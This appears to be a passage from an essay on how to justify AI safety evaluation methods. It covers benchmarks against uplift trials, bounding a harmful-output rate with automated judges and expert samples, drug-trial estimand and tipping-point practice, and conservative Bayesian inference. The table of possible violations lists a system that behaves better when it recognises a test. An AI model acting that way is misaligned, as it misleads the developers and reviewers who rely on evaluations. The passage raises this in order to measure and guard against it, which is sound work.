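The benchmark and the trial measure different things, and neither directly measures the chance that a malicious person would succeed. An evaluator has to make different assumptions to draw conclusions about that chance from each.

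| | Knowledge benchmark | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often a model answers expert-written questions correctly | How often novices complete tasks with and without AI |
| People | Novices can ask the right questions and spot wrong answers | The participants resemble people who would misuse AI |
| Tasks | Lack of knowledge is what holds novices back | Separate, partly simplified tasks resemble the whole process |
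| Models | The test brings out the model's ability | Models from mid-2025 are a guide to current ones |
| Data | The answer key is correct | The trial is large enough to detect a harmful effect |

Randomisation makes the trial's two groups comparable, but it does not make any of the assumptions in the right-hand column true. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Mythos 5.1 score comes from a much newer model than those in the trial, so part of the gap between the two results comes from the difference in models. But the trial's models were chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including the one used to score Mythos 5.1, so the newer model cannot explain the whole gap.

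The trial gives some reason to doubt the benchmark's assumptions about people and tasks. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and people with AI requested the right materials about as often as people without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for teaching manual skills.

Participants may also have used AI poorly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this does not show that heavier use would not have helped. Participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

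Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate how much it would help more skilled users. A trial that also randomly assigned how much training participants got in using AI could test the second possibility, but it would have to be much larger. At the success rate seen in the group without AI, a trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

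## An argument for a method choice, premise by premise

A developer that cannot wait for a larger trial still has to say why the method it used is good enough for the decision at hand. The safety-case proposals described above ask developers to justify their assumptions, but they do not set out an argument for relying on one method instead of another. Such an argument would need five premises:

1. The developer fixed the quantity to be measured and the decision threshold before seeing the results.
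2. The developer listed the available methods and the ways their assumptions could fail, and has reasons to think the list is adequate.
3. The developer tested the violations that data can reveal, with enough power to find one that would change the decision.
4. Any reference measurement has support from outside the data it judges.
5. Under the violations that remain, the largest possible error still leaves the risk below the threshold.

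If all five premises hold, no violation on the list could reverse the decision, so the developer can use the method even though some of its assumptions remain unchecked. The combined argument is an inference, not a published standard. The first premise closely follows drug regulation, and the second follows Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. No source states the other three in this form.

### A 1 per cent limit on harmful outputs

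Suppose a developer will release a system only if fewer than 1 per cent of its outputs are harmful. An automated judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 60, or 0.6 per cent. Experts read a separate random sample of 500 and find four harmful outputs, or 0.8 per cent.

Both figures are below the 1 per cent limit, but the true rate could still be above it. If the judge raises no false alarms and misses a share $m$ of harmful outputs, the true rate is $0.6/(1-m)$ per cent. This is below 1 per cent only if the judge misses under 40 per cent of harmful outputs, or under about 26 per cent after allowing for sampling error. The experts' figure does not depend on the judge, but their sample is small, so its one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 1.8 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of this size would contain four or fewer harmful outputs less than 5 per cent of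 the time.

An evaluator who tests first would check whether the two results are compatible. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, the experts should find about three harmful outputs, and the difference would be significant only if they found seven or more. They found four, so the judge passes the test and the evaluator reports 0.6 per cent.

The selection rule SLOPE gives the same answer. It moves down a list of estimates until their intervals stop overlapping. The experts' estimate comes first because it is less likely to be biased. Its margin of error is about 0.8 points, and the judge's is 0.15 points. The intervals overlap, so SLOPE selects the judge.

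Minimax regret requires a list of possible true values. Suppose the evaluator adds 1.2 per cent to the list, which is the true rate if the judge misses half of all harmful outputs. With absolute error as the loss, the rule selects the middle figure, 0.8 per cent, because it is off by at most 0.4 percentage points whichever listed value is true.

An evaluator who prefers a range can take the lower end from the judge and the upper end from the experts, each with its own margin of error.

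| Approach | Reported rate of harmful outputs | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing first | 0.6%, upper limit 0.74% | Yes |
| Data-driven selection | 0.6% | Yes |
| Minimax regret | 0.8% | Yes |
| Range | 0.5% to 1.8% | Cannot tell |

A safety case could cite any of the first three rows to support release, but the same data are compatible with nearly twice the permitted rate.

### Fixing the question before the results

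Drug companies have a strong interest in how their trials turn out, so regulators want them to commit to their methods beforehand. Under the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, the company running the trial states the objective first, then the estimand, then the main estimator, and then a sensitivity analysis of that estimator's assumptions. The company also describes the main analysis in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it exactly.

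The FDA, the American drug regulator, issued the addendum as non-binding guidance. When the company reports the results, it should say which analyses it planned beforehand, which it added while nobody knew who had received which treatment, and which it added after that.

Much of the addendum deals with events that make the estimand ambiguous, such as patients who stop taking the drug. Counting what happens to them afterwards gives the company a different estimand from counting only what happened while they were on treatment. Harmful outputs raise a similar problem when a filter blocks a reply before the user sees it. The developer could count that reply to measure the model or leave it out to measure the whole product, and a 1 per cent limit means little until the developer says which.

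The developer also needs to decide how strong a claim to make before seeing the results. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim with fairly low confidence that a system poses no risk, or make a weaker claim about the probability of harm with more confidence. Suppose the developer in the example had promised to release the system only if the experts' upper limit was below 1 per cent. With a sample of 500, that allows at most one harmful output. A system with a true rate of 0.8 per cent would pass only 9 per cent of the time, so the developer would have known beforehand that it needed a larger sample. A developer who sets the rule after seeing four harmful outputs can choose to require only a best estimate below 1 per cent, which four in 500 satisfies.

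One objection is that AI systems change quickly, and testers may discover a kind of harm that nobody had in mind when the developer wrote the plan. Drug regulation lets a company change the estimand during a trial, usually through a formal amendment, though the FDA warns that this can reduce the trial's credibility. An AI developer could likewise add tests, as long as reviewers can see which ones were added late. Late tests that reveal a danger should still count, because a developer has little reason to make its own system look dangerous, but reviewers should be more suspicious of late tests that make the system look safer.

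### Listing what could be wrong

In the example, the list would include at least these violations.

| Possible violation | Effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses harmful outputs | The judge's figure is too low | Experts read unflagged outputs |
| The judge flags harmless outputs | The judge's figure is too high | Experts read flagged outputs |
| The experts miss harmful outputs | Both the experts' figure and the estimated miss rate are too low | A second panel, or planted cases |
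| Harmful outputs come in clusters | Margins of error are too narrow | Sample whole conversations |
| Test requests differ from real ones | The error can go either way | Monitor use after release |
| The system behaves better when it recognises a test | Both figures are too low | Disguise the tests, which may fail |

Clustered failures are easy to overlook. If one user's long conversation produces ten harmful outputs, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that there is often good reason to expect correlated software failures. They cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusion.

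Nobody can prove such a list complete, but outside reviewers can at least add to it. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the company with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. If two groups work separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate a rough minimum for how much both have missed, as in the two reviews of database questions.

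Starting earlier also helps. Feakins and colleagues recommend a through-life approach that includes identifying hazards, working out how to control and monitor them, and setting an acceptable level of risk.

How well these replies work depends on the claim. For the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary use, the developer can compare the list with records of past incidents, and a careful list may well be adequate. For harm by a system acting on its own, the objection currently has no good answer, and under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, development would then stop. Leaving a margin between the worst listed error and the threshold protects against small unlisted violations but not large ones.

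### Tests that could change the decision

The compatibility test in the example was too weak to be useful. If the judge misses 40 per cent of harmful outputs, the true rate is exactly at the limit, but the experts would find seven or more harmful outputs only 24 per cent of the time. A judge bad enough to change the decision would therefore usually pass the test.

Checking the judge directly against the experts' four harmful outputs is no better. Even if the judge had flagged all four, its miss rate could be as high as 53 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 40 per cent, the experts would need at least six harmful outputs, even if the judge flagged every one.

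The developer can work out before the test how many outputs the experts need to read. If they found harmful outputs at a rate of 0.8 per cent, they would have to read about 7,000 random outputs to bring the upper limit below 1 per cent. They could read fewer if they read only unflagged outputs. The developer can run the judge on as many outputs as it likes, so suppose it runs enough to establish that the judge flags almost exactly 0.6 per cent. The experts then only have to show that harmful outputs among the rest add less than 0.4 points. If the true addition is 0.2 points, they would find about six harmful outputs in 3,000 unflagged ones, and that sample would be just large enough to show this.

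Pre-tests can distort the result, because samples that pass are not typical. This problem arises when the evaluator passes a design and then reports the usual estimate and margin of error as if no test had taken place. Here, the developer would instead use the expert readings to bound the judge's misses and carry that bound into the final figure. The result would then change gradually with what the experts find, instead of switching between two methods.

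Some of the violations cannot be tested before release. The FDA guidance recommends distinguishing testable from untestable assumptions and changing one assumption at a time, so readers can see which ones matter. When a company cannot thoroughly investigate departures from an assumption, regulators may refuse to base a decision on the combination of estimand and method that relies on it. A developer could adopt the same rule so that it does not treat an untestable assumption as harmless just because no test has contradicted it.

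### Where the reference gets its support

The calculations above treat the experts as correct. If they recognise only 80 per cent of harmful outputs, their upper limit rises from 1.8 to about 2.3 per cent, and the judge's estimated miss rate is too low as well. More readings by the same experts would not reveal either error. The problem would be worse if the developer had trained the judge on these experts' labels, since the judge would have learned to miss the same outputs.

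A heart-drug trial, ATLAS ACS 2-TIMI 51, had a comparable gap in its data. It randomly assigned 15,526 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a related emergency to a placebo or one of two doses of rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots. Little (2018) reports in *Missing Data in Clinical Trials* that the combined rivaroxaban groups had a 16 per cent lower rate of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death than the placebo group, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 26 per cent.

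But many patients had left the trial early. Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist and a member of the FDA's advisory panel, explained to CardioExchange (2013), a cardiology news site, how this could bias the results. Patients who left because rivaroxaban made them bleed might also have been at higher risk of the clots the trial was counting. Their later heart attacks would then be missing from the rivaroxaban groups, and the drug would look better than it was. No one could tell from the trial's own records whether this had happened.

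According to CardioExchange, the manufacturer therefore traced 843 of the 1,338 patients whose survival was unknown and established whether they were alive. This is the kind of support the fourth premise requires, because it does not assume that patients who left were like those who stayed. But it was incomplete, since more than a third of the 1,338 remained untraced, and knowing that a patient is alive does not show whether they have had a stroke.

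Checking a reference against a second source may be enough for a decision if the second source is unlikely to share the first one's errors. It cannot give certainty, because each reference needs another to support it, without end. The developer in the example could plant known harmful outputs among those the experts read, use a second panel trained elsewhere, and look for complaints from early users. A violation would go unnoticed only if it affected all of these checks in the same way. A subtle kind of harm that neither experts nor users recognise might do this, so it belongs on the list of remaining violations.

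### How large the remaining error can be

Once the tests are done, the developer has to ask how much damage the untested violations could do. Drug regulators have a tool for this, the tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst makes an assumption progressively worse until the conclusion changes. The 40 per cent miss rate in the example is a tipping point, and the breakdown values mentioned earlier are the same idea. For rivaroxaban, Little describes the following steps:

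1. Estimate each departing patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death at the time of leaving, assuming that patients who left were like those who stayed.
2. Raise this risk by a chosen percentage, but only for patients on rivaroxaban.
3. Simulate what would have happened to these patients by the end of the trial, repeat this several times and combine the results.
4. Increase the percentage until the drug's benefit is no longer statistically significant.

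In the main analysis, which stopped counting events 30 days after a patient's last dose, the risk would have had to rise by 2,300 per cent to reach the tipping point. In a second analysis, which counted all events up to the end of the study, a rise of 160 per cent was enough, probably because this analysis left more time unobserved. *The treatment of missing data in a large cardiovascular clinical outcomes study* (Little, Wang and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the findings were robust, and that adding the results of a follow-up study on survival made little difference.

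The FDA's reviewers and advisers disagreed. Thomas Marciniak, who led the medical review, pointed out in a memo quoted by MDedge that about 12 per cent of patients had incomplete follow-up, while event rates differed between the groups by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. In January 2014 the panel voted 10 to 0, with one abstention, against approving this use. CardioExchange's *FDA Panel Once Again Rejects ACS Indication for Rivaroxaban* (2014) reports that one member, Linda Fried, thought the trial was probably positive overall but "not robust enough". She also cited the lack of a second trial to confirm the result.

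Both sides could be right about the numbers. A tipping point is the size of the departure from an assumption that would change the conclusion, and someone still has to judge whether a departure that large is plausible. Marciniak's comparison shows that missing patients could in principle account for the whole benefit, while the tipping points show how different from the other patients they would have to be. If the company and the regulator had agreed beforehand on the largest plausible difference, the analysis could have settled at least that part of the dispute.

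A developer can make such an agreement with its reviewers. Suppose planted cases and expert readings persuade everyone that the judge misses at most 20 per cent of harmful outputs. The judge's upper limit is 0.74 per cent, so the true rate is at most $0.74/0.8$, or about 0.93 per cent, and the system passes. If the reviewers accept only that the judge misses at most 50 per cent, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, and the system fails.

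The calculation has to use error rather than regret. When minimax regret selected 0.8 per cent, its worst case was a true rate of 1.2 per cent. The regret of 0.4 points was the smallest available, but in that case users would still have received more harmful outputs than the developer had promised to allow.

Critics of worst-case reasoning reply that almost nothing can pass such a standard, and that delaying a useful system also does harm. But the developer only has to consider violations within limits it can defend. The first objection would hold if the worst case included everything imaginable, because the judge's data alone cannot rule out that every unflagged output is harmful. The harm from delay is a good reason to choose a higher threshold before testing, but it should not influence the estimate of the error, because it does not affect how many harmful outputs the judge misses. A developer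 whose system narrowly fails can also release it to a small group first, which limits the harm while the developer collects better data.

### Probabilities in place of worst cases

A Bayesian would object more fundamentally that judging by the worst case ignores how likely that case is. The Bayesian would have the developer assign probabilities to the possible rates of harmful outputs and update them with the test results.

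The starting probabilities, called the prior, make little difference when data are plentiful but matter a great deal when there are few failures, as is usual in safety tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that forcing assessors to state a complete prior adds assumptions they cannot justify. An assessor might have good reasons to be 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, but no opinion about how the remaining 20 per cent is distributed.

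Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, keeps only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and takes the worst answer over every prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate $X$ is at or below a goal $\epsilon$, and is certain that it is no lower than some minimum. A record of $k$ failures in $n$ trials has a probability proportional to $L(x)=x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$ if the true rate is $x$. After such a record, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit $p$, which is higher than the goal, is at least

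$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1)+(1-\theta)\,L(x_2)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the rate, between the minimum and the goal, that makes the observed record least likely, and $x_2$ is the rate, above the limit, that makes it most likely. The worst prior therefore puts all of the assessor's confidence that the rate meets the goal at $x_1$ and all of the doubt at $x_2$.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. They ask how many miles without a fatality would give 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The goal is a rate 100 times lower.

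| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

The method can therefore require less testing than a classical test, which partly answers the objection that it is too cautious. The reduction comes entirely from the prior confidence, so the assessor has to justify that confidence with evidence about the design.

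In the 1 per cent example, suppose the developer can defend 90 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is at most 0.2 per cent, and is sure that it is at least 0.1 per cent. If the experts had found no harmful outputs in 500, the formula would give at least 99.8 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit, or at least 86 per cent if the prior confidence were only 10 per cent. The experts actually found four, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to about 7 per cent even with 90 per cent prior confidence. It falls this far because four harmful outputs in 500 would be very unlikely at a true rate of 0.1 per cent but unsurprising at 1 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives about 56 per cent, so neither analysis would justify release.

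The gap between the two versions can be large even without failures. In a calculation by Salako and Muhammad, a program must reach a 99 per cent probability of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. If the assessor's prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 tasks without failure. If the assessor keeps only a few facts about that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, it must handle 46,861. If the assessor specifies too few prior beliefs, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, no matter how many other tasks succeed.

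Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. They argue that the result shows how little the assessor's evidence rules out, and that the remedy is stronger evidence that the software is reliable. Their reply is fair when the assessor can get such evidence. They concede that for extremely high reliability targets, the assessor's partial beliefs will strongly influence the answer.

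The method also requires the assessor to choose the quantity of interest first. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst case for every quantity. A prior that gives a cautious estimate of the probability that the failure rate is below a limit can give an overly optimistic estimate of the average failure rate, so an assessor who changes the quantity has to redo the analysis.

Developers often want to reuse tests of an earlier version, but even a small doubt about whether those tests still apply can require a lot of new testing. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the claim in the table with 90 per cent prior confidence, and the manufacturer then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs about 19 million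 more miles, and at 80 per cent confidence it needs about 170 million.

Prior confidence of this kind is easier to defend in established industries. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses, partly because its developers had to meet a strict safety standard. An AI developer with no such standard to meet would need other evidence to support 90 per cent prior confidence, such as the record of earlier models whose true rates of harmful outputs later became known.
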